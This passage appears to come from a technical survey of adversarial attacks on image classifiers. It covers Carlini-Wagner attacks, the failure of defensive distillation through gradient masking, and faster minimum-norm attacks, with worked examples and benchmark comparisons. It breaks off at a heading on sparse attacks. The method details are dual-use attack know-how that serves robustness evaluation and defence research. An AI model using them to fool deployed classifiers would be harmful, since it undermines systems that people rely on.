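Carlini and Wagner also produced the code for all the competing attacks, reimplementing DeepFool, FGSM and iterative gradient sign and modifying the CleverHans version of JSMA. They developed their own L2 attack through a large search over loss functions and ways to keep pixels in range, but ran iterative gradient sign with one step size, 1/256. Similar tuning might well narrow some of the gaps. They released their code, so others could check.

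### How much slower the Carlini-Wagner attacks are

Carlini and Wagner reported relative speeds but no running times because, they wrote, "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". Their L2 code ran hundreds of attacks at once on a GPU, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, and their FGSM code was also parallel. They had not parallelised their L0 and L∞ attacks or JSMA.

| Carlini-Wagner attack | Compared with | Slower by |
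|---|---|---|
| L0 | their optimised JSMA | 2 to 10 times |
| L2 and L∞ | most earlier attacks | 10 to 100 times |
| L2 and L∞ | iterative gradient sign | 10 times |

The optimised JSMA was 50 times faster than the CleverHans original, so the L0 attack, though slower than the optimised version, would have been 5 to 25 times faster than the original. The L2 and L∞ ratios are just as sensitive to implementation. Running attacks in parallel changed their speed by a factor of 10 to 100, which is as large as the ratios themselves, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain how they allowed for this. They also do not report the hardware, number of gradient steps or pass counts for the timings. The ratios are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

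Rony later reported that the L2 attack took more than 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images, or about two minutes per image. This fits Carlini and Wagner's remark that no attack took longer than a few minutes. The search for the constant c takes up much of that time. On MNIST, Rony found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, and that networks trained on adversarial examples often needed larger values.

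An attack that takes two minutes is practical for fooling a classifier once, but its running time is a problem for a defender who wants to train on adversarial examples. Even at one second per image, attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once would take about 14 hours.

### Defensive distillation: the results that looked like robustness

Papernot, McDaniel and three co-authors proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They tested it with JSMA, an attack that Papernot and McDaniel had helped to invent. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images per dataset, and each attack could change at most 112 values. The table shows the share of the 900 attacks per dataset that succeeded at several training temperatures T, the constant that divides the logits during training.

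| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 1.37 percentage points and added no computation at test time. Tests with a second attack seemed to confirm that it worked. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled an ordinary MNIST network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time.

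The inventors attributed this to smoothness. At a high temperature T, dividing by T shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities, and they argued that training stores this low sensitivity in the weights, so that it remains when T returns to 1. Their measurements seemed to support this explanation. The distilled network's average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

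They also estimated robustness as the average share of input values that JSMA had to change. On MNIST, this share rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But they limited the attack to 112 changes, or 14.29% of an MNIST image, so the second figure probably reflects that limit rather than the distance to any adversarial example.

### Where the gradient goes

Suppose an ordinary network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than one rival class, and this lead falls steadily to zero at an L2 distance of 0.2 from the image. Distillation at T = 100 would multiply every logit by roughly 100.

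| | Ordinary network | Logits times 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct class at the image | 5 | 500 |
| Rival's probability at the image | 0.0067 | about 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| Slope of that probability at the image | 0.17 | about 10⁻²¹⁴ |
| Slope of that probability at the boundary | 6.25 | 625 |
| Slope of the logit lead | 25 | 2,500 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The boundary has not moved, so the image is as vulnerable as before. The probability is now flat around the image and a hundred times steeper at the boundary. The inventors' argument about smoothness fails because returning T to 1 undoes the division that made the derivatives small.

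Rounding then makes the nearly flat loss completely flat. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a rival class's probability becomes exactly zero once its logit trails the correct class's by about 104. At a lead of only about 17, 32-bit arithmetic already rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. Between 17 and 104, the gradient still pushes the rival's logit up but no longer pushes the correct one down. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can tolerate a tiny gradient, but not one that is missing the part that lowers the correct class's logit.

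Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the same two errors, which they call rounding and underflow, and relate their size to the gap between the two largest logits. To reduce the errors, they divide the logits by this gap at every step, with a scaling factor derived from the analysis. They report stronger attacks than with the logit-gap loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

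### Why the older attacks fail and the Carlini-Wagner attacks do not

L-BFGS, DeepFool, FGSM and JSMA-F all fail on a distilled network because they depend on its output probabilities. L-BFGS gets a zero gradient and stops, FGSM takes the sign of zero and leaves the image unchanged, and JSMA-F finds no suitable pixel to change. For the targeted attacks, the failure is partly due to the implementation. The gradient of the target's cross-entropy is largest when the network is certain of another class, and it vanishes only if the program rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits would have kept a usable gradient.

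JSMA-Z needs a separate explanation, since it uses the logits and its gradients don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner point out that it gives a change in the logit of a very unlikely class the same weight as a change in a leading one, and they argue that larger logits magnify this fault. But scale alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every pixel-pair score by 10,000 and leaves the ranking, and so the attack's choices, the same. The distilled network must also differ in the relative sizes of its derivatives, perhaps because it learned from probabilities for all ten classes instead of a single correct label.

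In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner made JSMA effective against distilled networks with a few small changes. They used the probabilities, divided the logits by T before the softmax, and replaced the product of the two scores with a difference. The last change can't alter which pixel ranks first, because the two scores are equal and opposite when the attack uses probabilities, so the improvement came from the division. The attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average, without searching over pairs of pixels. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels changed, so the defended network was if anything easier to fool, though Carlini and Wagner caution that they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

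Their three main attacks need no such change, because the gradient of the logit gap does not vanish when the logits are large, and the search for c adjusts to the larger values. The attacks succeeded every time on distilled networks. The table gives the mean distance for a random target.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
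| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. The larger distances are still tiny. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than three steps out of 255. It is unclear whether the distillation temperature caused the rise, because Carlini and Wagner varied it only on MNIST.

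The MNIST temperature test is the paper's clearest result for telling a failed search from a robust network. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each with JSMA and with their L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, as the inventors of defensive distillation had found. The mean distance to the adversarial examples found by the L2 attack did not change with temperature (correlation −0.05). Adversarial examples were therefore just as close at high temperatures, but JSMA became worse at finding them.

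In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accept the result and write that the defence destroys gradients that attacks such as FGSM and JSMA need "instead of reducing the model's error". They propose a version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs, and they test it on MNIST against both direct attacks and transferred examples. They call this evaluation preliminary, and a Carlini-Wagner-style optimisation attack could still evade the new network at some confidence settings.

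### Gradient masking beyond distillation

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the model's gradients no longer help an attack find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. Some used operations with no derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient exploded or vanished. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

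They list five warning signs that an attack, and not the model, has reached its limit:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them.
- Success stays below 100% when the budget is unlimited.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

FGSM shows the third sign on Carlini and Wagner's ordinary networks, even though they had no defence. A model can also pass all five tests and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, after other researchers had begun to treat the list as proof. The signs are still useful for finding mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes masking as one of the most common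 reasons that a defence looks effective and then breaks, and finds that two existing tests would have exposed the problem in the defence it examines.

Gradient masking can occur even without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled from empty bubbles on voting ballots and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The task is easy, and the networks made their predictions with complete confidence. For a ResNet-20, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubble images, whereas it was never zero for a linear model trained on the same data. An evaluation using only PGD would have ranked the ResNet as more robust than the linear model.

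The logit gap protects an attack from this failure, but Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle still mask the gradient. When they compared losses on 43 defended models, robust accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points higher than under their scale-free loss on the same model, and never more than 5 points lower.

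## Faster minimum-norm attacks for L2 and L-infinity

The search for the constant c accounts for much of the computation in the Carlini-Wagner (CW) L2 attack, which can take 90,000 gradient steps per target class in Carlini's released code. Most later minimum-norm attacks keep the logit gap or a similar loss and are designed to reach the decision boundary in a single short run.

| Attack | Norms (of L2 and L∞) | Passes per step | What replaces the search for c |
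|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | both | 1 forward, 1 backward per class | a jump to the nearest linearised boundary |
| DDN | L2 | 1 forward, 1 backward | a radius that grows or shrinks at every step |
| FMN | both | 1 forward, 1 backward | the same, with an estimated starting radius |
| ALMA | L2 | 1 forward, 1 backward | a penalty weight that changes at every step |
| PDGD, PDPGD | both | 1 forward, 1 backward | a penalty weight that changes at every step |
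| Brendel-Bethge | both | 1 forward, 1 backward, and a small optimisation problem | a walk along the boundary |
| APGD-min | both | 1 forward, 1 backward | a moving radius added to APGD |

The reported speed-ups over CW depend on how many steps CW ran for. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, 1,000 steps per value of c were nearly always enough, so a speed-up measured against CW with 10,000 steps may include a factor of ten that running CW for 1,000 steps would also give.

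### DeepFool: a jump to the nearest boundary

DeepFool predates the CW attacks. It needs only an image and the network, with no target class, penalty constant or step size. Let k₀ be the original class. For every other class k, the attack computes two things at the current image:

- the gap f_k = Z_k − Z_k₀, which is negative until class k overtakes the original class
- the slope w_k = ∇Z_k − ∇Z_k₀.

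If the logits were linear, the boundary with class k would lie at L2 distance |f_k| / ‖w_k‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest distance and takes the step

r = (|f_l| / ‖w_l‖₂²) · w_l.

DeepFool then recomputes the gaps and slopes at the new image and repeats until the label changes. At the end it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary. For L∞, the distance becomes |f_k| / ‖w_k‖₁ and the step becomes (|f_l| / ‖w_l‖₁) · sign(w_l).

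DeepFool can fail when pixels are clipped to their valid range, as the four-pixel network from the JSMA example shows. The network's logits for classes A, B and C start at 5.5, 0 and 2. B's logit is 5.5 below A's, and the difference B − A has slope (3, 2, 3, 2), so the boundary with B is 1.08 away in L2 distance. C's logit is 3.5 below A's, and the difference C − A has slope (−1, 1, 2, 3), so the boundary with C is 0.90 away. DeepFool therefore moves toward C and reaches the boundary in one step with the change (−0.23, 0.23, 0.47, 0.70). Every pixel started at 0, so this step makes the first pixel negative. Clipping it back to 0 leaves C's logit 0.23 below A's, and the label doesn't change. The smallest valid change that reaches the boundary is (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75), with an L2 norm of 0.94.

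*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) lists this missing limit on pixel values among DeepFool's weaknesses, and adds that DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example without trying to reduce the perturbation. Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), addresses both. It finds the nearest point on the linearised boundary that is also a valid image, and it biases its steps back towards the original. It still needs a gradient for every class, so 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 take 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

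Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps. Two steps on a ten-class problem take 23 passes, including the final check of the label. On the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, about six times as long as FGSM but a small fraction of L-BFGS's time. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, it took 0.8 seconds on a small graphics card. Under L∞, its changes were 1.9 to 3 times smaller than FGSM's on four networks. CW, a later attack, found much smaller L2 changes than DeepFool but used far more computation.

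DeepFool performs much worse on networks trained to resist attacks. Rony ran it on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with an L2 limit of 1.5 and up to 100 steps. The network's accuracy was still 93.1%, compared with 67.3% under the strongest of three attacks on each image. On an ordinary ImageNet network, however, DeepFool's median change was 0.27, smaller than the 0.40 from a full CW run, although it failed on 1.5% of the images.

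### DDN: a moving radius instead of a penalty

Rony kept the iterative search and removed the constant c. The attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), chooses the direction of the perturbation with the gradient and its length with a separate rule. Its inputs are the image, the label, the number of steps, a step length α, a starting radius ε and a factor γ. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, scale it to length α and add it to the perturbation.
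2. If the current image already fools the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length exactly ε, clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to values that an image file can store.

The attack returns the shortest perturbation it found that fools the network. Cross-entropy causes fewer problems here than in a penalty method, because the radius depends only on the predicted label and scaling the gradient removes the effect of its size.

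The two-pixel network used for BIM has a margin of 0.5 − 10a + 10 · |b − 0.02|, where a and b are the changes to its pixels. The smallest L2 change that succeeds is just beyond (0.05, 0.02), which has length 0.054. The table shows DDN's steps from the original image with ε = 0.06, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

| Step | Fooled before the step? | New radius | Gradient step | Perturbation (a, b) | Margin |
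|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.066 | up, up | (0.047, 0.047) | 0.30 |
| 2 | no | 0.073 | up, down | (0.072, 0.010) | −0.12 |
| 3 | yes | 0.065 | up, up | (0.060, 0.025) | −0.05 |
| 4 | yes | 0.059 | up, down | (0.058, −0.006) | 0.18 |
| 5 | no | 0.065 | up, up | (0.062, 0.019) | −0.11 |

After five steps the best length is 0.065, 20% more than necessary. Step 4 failed even though its radius was large enough, because the gradient step overshot in the second pixel. DDN enlarged the radius anyway, since it does not distinguish a bad direction from a radius that is too small. Shorter steps reduce this error, and Rony et al. lower α from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve during the run.

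The default starting radius is 1 and the default γ is 0.05. A hundred consecutive successes would shrink the radius to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change an image file can store. When successes and failures alternate near the boundary, each pair multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search becomes finer.

Rony et al. base their main speed claim on attacks against the Inception v3 network with 1,000 ImageNet images. DDN with 100 steps took under 10 minutes, while CW with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps at each took over 35 hours. CW took 215 times as long, but it had a very generous step budget. They also ran CW with a maximum of 100 steps, either all at one value of c or divided among four values. For these short runs, they used a grid search on each dataset to choose the best learning rate and starting constant for CW, but kept the same DDN settings for every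 dataset. The table gives the median L2 change for untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | CW, 1 × 100 steps | CW, 4 × 25 steps | CW, 9 × 10,000 steps | DDN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.145 | 0.133 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

DDN performs best on all three datasets in this comparison, which is a fair test of short runs. The gap is widest for hard targets. On MNIST, with the hardest target class for each image, CW with 100 steps and a single value of c succeeded 31.7% of the time, while DDN succeeded 100% of the time.

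DDN's lead over the full CW attack on ImageNet is less certain. Carlini and Wagner attacked 100 target classes per image, kept the smallest change, and reported a mean L2 distance of 0.32. On the same architecture, Rony et al. got a mean of 0.47 with a single untargeted CW run and 0.36 with 1,000 steps of DDN. The two teams used different images, but the untargeted CW run seems to have often settled on a class other than the nearest one.

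Rony and colleagues wanted an attack that needed few steps, partly so they could use it in adversarial training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 ordinary epochs, then for 30 epochs on DDN examples. Generating these examples took 100 steps per batch, so each of the 30 epochs took about 100 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The network had 67.6% accuracy against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained against L∞ perturbations.

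### FMN: the moving radius under other norms

DDN's habit of rescaling the perturbation to the full radius works poorly outside L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, replaced it with a projection, which changes the perturbation only if it is too large. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) covers L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It uses the logit gap instead of cross-entropy, and its rule for the radius depends on what the attack has found so far:

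- Before the first adversarial example, the radius is the current size of δ plus the gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient. This is the estimated distance to the boundary, as for a linear classifier.
- If the attack has succeeded before but the current image doesn't fool the network, the radius grows by the factor 1 + γ.
- If the current image fools the network, the radius becomes the smaller of ε(1 − γ) and the best size found so far.

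The factor γ shrinks during the run, so the oscillation around the boundary gets smaller. On the two-pixel network, the margin is 0.7 and the gradient has an L1 norm of 20, so the first L∞ radius is 0.7/20 = 0.035. If the step is long enough to reach the corner of the ball with that radius, the perturbation becomes (0.035, 0.035) and the margin falls to 0.3. The next radius is 0.035 + 0.3/20 = 0.05, the smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version that also tunes the attack's settings, starts with an infinite radius instead, so the radius does not limit the first steps.

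Even under L∞, FMN moves along the gradient, scaled to an L2 length of α, rather than along its sign. A step of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 0.018, so Pintor and colleagues start with much longer L∞ steps, of 10 to 1,000. Clipping such a step to a small radius leaves most coordinates at their limits, so the result resembles a sign step.

The speed claims for these attacks rest on the number of queries and the time per query, where a query is one forward pass and the work that follows it. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, an L∞ query took 25 milliseconds with FMN, 61 with Brendel-Bethge and 85 with FAB. Under L2, a query took 26 milliseconds with CW and 25 with FMN, so any speed advantage FMN has over CW must come from needing fewer queries. The next table shows the number of queries each untargeted L2 attack needed to come within 10% of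 the perturbation size it reached after 1,000 queries.

| Network | CW | Brendel-Bethge | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 110 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| MNIST, trained against L∞ | 799 | 24 | 136 | 94 |
| MNIST, trained against L2 | 335 | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| MNIST, provable defence | – | 337 | 474 | 190 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | 67 | 22 | 13 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with extra data | 39 | 23 | 20 | 23 |
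| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 33 | 22 | 4 | 7 |

CW's disadvantage is large on MNIST and much smaller on CIFAR-10. The counts favour attacks that stop improving early, even if the perturbation they find is larger than necessary, so they should be read alongside the perturbation sizes. On the first CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation sizes after 1,000 queries were 0.61 for FMN, 0.63 for Brendel-Bethge, 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for CW. On the MNIST network trained against L∞, they were 1.23, 1.34, 1.71 and 4.22, in the same order.

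CW had a comparable budget in this experiment. Pintor and colleagues gave it nine values of c with up to 250 steps each and tried up to 16 combinations of starting constant and learning rate per image. But if each value uses all its steps, a limit of 1,000 queries ends a run after four of the nine. It is fair to count the queries used to search for c, though someone with only 1,000 queries could choose fewer and shorter runs. With one setting for all images instead of the best one for each, the medians on the same CIFAR-10 network were 0.66 for DDN, 0.67 for FMN and 0.86 for CW.

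Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet networks, at 1,000 queries each. Under L∞, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0% on one network, and both succeeded on 49.0% on the other. The L∞ limit was 0.0004, about a tenth of the smallest change an image file can store, so saving the image would erase these changes. The test still measures how well the attacks search.

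### ALMA: a penalty weight that adjusts itself

An attack can also keep the penalty and correct its weight during the run, instead of replacing the penalty with a radius. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) adapts a standard technique from constrained optimisation that alternates between minimising an objective with fixed weights and updating the weights. This alternation takes too many steps for an attack, so the adapted version, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the weights at every step.

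ALMA minimises the squared or plain distance, or any other differentiable distance, plus a penalty P(d, ρ, μ). Here d is the scale-free DLR loss with its sign reversed, so it is positive while the label is correct. The weight μ plays the part of c, and ρ controls how sharply the penalty rises. The penalty's slope with respect to d is

- μ + 2μρd + ρ²d²/2 while the label is still correct (d ≥ 0)
- μ / (1 − ρd)² once the network is fooled (d < 0).

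At each step, the attack moves μ part of the way towards that slope. Suppose μ and ρ are both 1 and the logits are 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, so d = 0.5 and the slope is 2.125. If the new μ is 90% of the old μ plus 10% of the slope, it rises to 1.11. If the attack had succeeded with d = −0.5, the slope would be 0.44 and μ would fall to 0.94. The weight therefore rises while the attack is failing and falls while it is succeeding, as c does between runs in CW's search.

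ALMA smooths the weight μ by keeping most of its old value at each update. On one MNIST image, removing this smoothing caused sudden spikes in μ and a final perturbation of length 2.13, compared with 1.71 with smoothing. Every ten steps, the attack multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and d has not fallen by at least 5%. The learning rate stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its starting value.

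Rony and colleagues counted forward and backward passes instead of timing the attacks. The table gives the median L2 change and the total number of passes per image, each as a geometric mean over three networks, two of them trained to resist attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 passes | ImageNet median | ImageNet passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, 9 × 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 15,950 | 0.57 | 14,494 |
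| CW, 9 × 10,000 steps | 0.40 | 156,160 | 0.57 | 134,955 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.42 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 2,000 | 0.36 | 2,000 |
| FAB, 100 steps | 0.41 | 1,201 | 0.35 | 2,710 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 0.40 | 200 | 0.38 | 200 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 2,000 |
| Targeted APGD with a search over ε | 0.38 | 10,666 | 0.34 | 12,164 |

The first two rows show that running CW for ten times as many steps left both medians unchanged, so the fairer comparison is with 9 × 1,000 steps. ALMA matched that result on CIFAR-10 with one eightieth of the passes. The table has no CW row at 200 or 2,000 passes, so it doesn't show how much worse CW performs with ALMA's budget. ALMA, DDN and FMN do have equal budgets, and ALMA's margin over FMN is only 0.01 to 0.02 at 1,000 steps.

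On MNIST, ALMA with 1,000 steps succeeded on every image for all four networks, and its median of 1.61 equalled DDN's. CW's reported success rate of 40% is another geometric mean, lowered by a 3% rate on a network with a provable defence. More steps did not help there either, so the failure came from CW's search rather than from too few steps.

### PDGD and PDPGD: two players and a proximal step

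Matyasko and Chau describe the attack as a game. One player chooses δ to minimise

λ₁ · ‖δ‖ + λ₂ · log(1 + eᵐ),

where m is the logit gap and the two weights are positive and sum to 1. The other player sets the weights. If the network still gives the correct label, λ₂ rises and the next step tries harder to fool the network. Once the label is wrong, λ₂ can fall and the next step does more to shorten δ. The smooth loss supplies a gradient for δ, but only the actual label moves the weights. The general formula, as printed, penalises misclassification, which is the wrong way round, though the text explains the rule correctly.

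Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) uses the Adam optimiser for δ, so it needs a norm with a useful gradient. For L∞ the gradient touches only the largest coordinate, which is why Carlini and Wagner had to replace the norm with a threshold. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) solves the problem in another way. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a proximal operator, which finds the best compromise between a smaller norm and staying close to the new point:

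- Under L2, it shortens the whole perturbation by a fixed length λ, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that.
- Under L∞, it lowers the largest coordinates to a common level, removing a total of λ.

The changes of 0.50 and 0.49 made plain gradient descent oscillate. With λ = 0.05, the operator removes 0.03 from the first and 0.02 from the second, so both become 0.47. The L∞ version has to sort the coordinates, which takes little time compared with a pass through the network.

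Matyasko and Chau report that their attacks beat the best earlier ones under all four norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. Their attacks ran for 500 steps. CW ran without early stopping for 9 × 10,000 steps on the two smaller datasets and 9 × 1,000 on the third, which is 180 and 18 times as many. This gave CW an advantage in steps, but they list one learning rate for it and chose their own from three. PDGD and PDPGD also take more than 500 steps in total, because after any number of random restarts they refine the best result for another 500. A run with ten restarts therefore takes 5,500.

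PGD also ran for 500 steps in their tests, but it needed a separate run for each of the five perturbation limits per network.

### Brendel-Bethge: a walk along the boundary

All the attacks described so far start at or near the original image, where a defended network's gradient may be flat or misleading. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) instead starts from an image that the network already labels differently. In the paper's experiments, this was the closest such image in the dataset. A binary search along the line between the two images finds the decision boundary in up to ten forward passes, and the attack then follows the boundary towards the original.

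Each step solves a small optimisation problem. Let x̃ be the current image, m its logit gap and b the gradient of that gap. The attack looks for the step s that brings x̃ + s as close as possible to the original in the chosen norm, under these conditions:

- every pixel stays in its valid range
- b · s = −m, so that the new image lies on the boundary if the gap is locally linear
- the L2 length of s stays within a set limit, called the trust region.

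The second condition needs the minus sign, which the paper leaves out. With the linear classifier w = (3, −4, 0), the starting point (−0.33, 0, 0) is on the boundary, 0.27 from the boundary point nearest the clean input, (−0.12, 0.16, 0). If the trust region allows a step of 0.27, the attack reaches that point in one step. On a deep network the boundary curves, so the attack must recompute b and take several steps. The trust region is the attack's only setting.

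Brendel and colleagues write that their L2 attack generally needs "only about 10 to 20 queries" to come close to convergence, while CW often needs several hundred iterations. They tested six networks, five of them defended, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They gave CW a comparable budget, with the same query counts and up to 96 combinations of settings, each repeated five times. The 10 to 20 queries are a best case, because Brendel and colleagues plotted the result of the best setting at each query count and did not include the many runs needed to find that setting. With one setting and one repetition, their attack's results were 15% to 19% worse, about the same loss as for PGD and CW.

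The query counts from Pintor and colleagues partly support the claim. In 11 of their 14 L2 tests, including the targeted ones, Brendel-Bethge needed 20 to 29 queries. CW needed 100 to 913 in the MNIST tests where it produced a figure, but only 33 to 144 on CIFAR-10, so "several hundred" describes the harder MNIST networks and not CW in general. Brendel co-authored both papers, so this is not an independent check.

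The Brendel-Bethge attack's median L2 change was 1.15 on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, compared with 3.24 for CW and 1.59 for DDN. On their CIFAR-10 network the three attacks were almost equal, at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.73. DDN matched Brendel-Bethge on a distilled MNIST network, at 1.07, even though it uses cross-entropy. This is probably because DDN scales each gradient to a fixed length, which makes tiny gradients usable as long as they are not zero.

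Brendel and colleagues' attack solves an optimisation problem at each step, which query counts leave out. They say that this hardly affects the running time. That holds in Pintor and colleagues' timings for untargeted L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where each query took 27 milliseconds, compared with 26 for CW. In targeted attacks on their undefended MNIST network, each query took 26 milliseconds, compared with 4 for CW. Rony and colleagues wanted to include the attack in their own comparison but gave up because the official implementations kept crashing. When it did run, its median distances were worse than FAB's.

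Under L∞, Brendel and colleagues' attack overtook PGD after about ten queries. At perturbation limits chosen so that the best attack left roughly half the images correctly classified, it lowered accuracy on an ordinary ImageNet network to 37.0%, against 51.0% for PGD. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.1 percentage points. Brendel and colleagues, Pintor and colleagues, and Matyasko and Chau all left Carlini and Wagner's (CW) L∞ attack out of their experiments. The published claims of being faster than CW therefore apply to L2, while the L∞ claims are relative to PGD, FAB and one another.

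### APGD-min: a fixed-budget attack with a moving radius

In Rony and colleagues' table, targeted APGD found very small changes to CIFAR-10 images, but its search over ε used more than 10,000 passes per image. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues presented a version that needs one run of 500 steps, or 1,000 passes.

Their APGD-min keeps APGD's projected steps with momentum and its checkpoints, and adds a radius that changes for each image. It borrows the radius rule from FMN:

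1. Estimate the first radius from the logit gap and the dual norm of the gradient.
2. After a success, shrink the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far. After a failure, enlarge it.
3. Multiply the step size by the same ratio as the radius, so that the two stay in proportion.
4. At a checkpoint where APGD would halve its step, halve it and restart from the best adversarial example.

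The changes in radius become smaller along a cosine curve. The attack runs with either cross-entropy or the scale-free DLR loss.

Scionis and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to divide a budget of passes among APGD-min, FMN, ALMA, DDN, PDGD and PDPGD. At each stage, the algorithm gives more passes to the attack that, per added pass, brings the combined result closest to the best known one. Under L∞, with 4,000 passes, APGD-min received 3,200 and FMN 800. With 12,000 passes, APGD-min received 7,500, PDPGD 3,500 and FMN 1,000. Under L2, with 4,000 passes, APGD-min received 1,600, PDGD 1,400 and ALMA 1,000, while DDN and FMN received none. Scionis and colleagues give no separate speed figure for APGD-min and did not test CW.

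These shares measure how well the attacks complement one another, not how fast each one is. DDN may have received no share because PDGD and ALMA already found what it would have found. Most of APGD-min's share under L∞ went to random restarts, so 1,000 passes were not enough for it to find everything it could.

The researchers compared the combined attacks with AutoAttack on 13 defended networks that were not used to divide the budget. At AutoAttack's usual L2 limits, the combination with 4,000 passes left equal or lower accuracy on all 13. Under L∞, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only five networks even with 12,000 passes, and AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average. AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on these tests, but tested only one limit.

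## Later sparse attacks: faster saliency maps, sigma-zero and others

Like the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, later L0 attacks face the difficulty that the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient for choosing which pixel to restore.

An L0 budget is also not convex. If one perturbation changes only pixel 1 and another changes only pixel 2, each has an L0 distance of 1, but their average has an L0 distance of 2. Moving in a straight line between two sparse solutions can therefore take an attack over the budget. The attack has to search over sets of pixels instead, and a CIFAR-10 image has more than 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels.

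### Maximal JSMA

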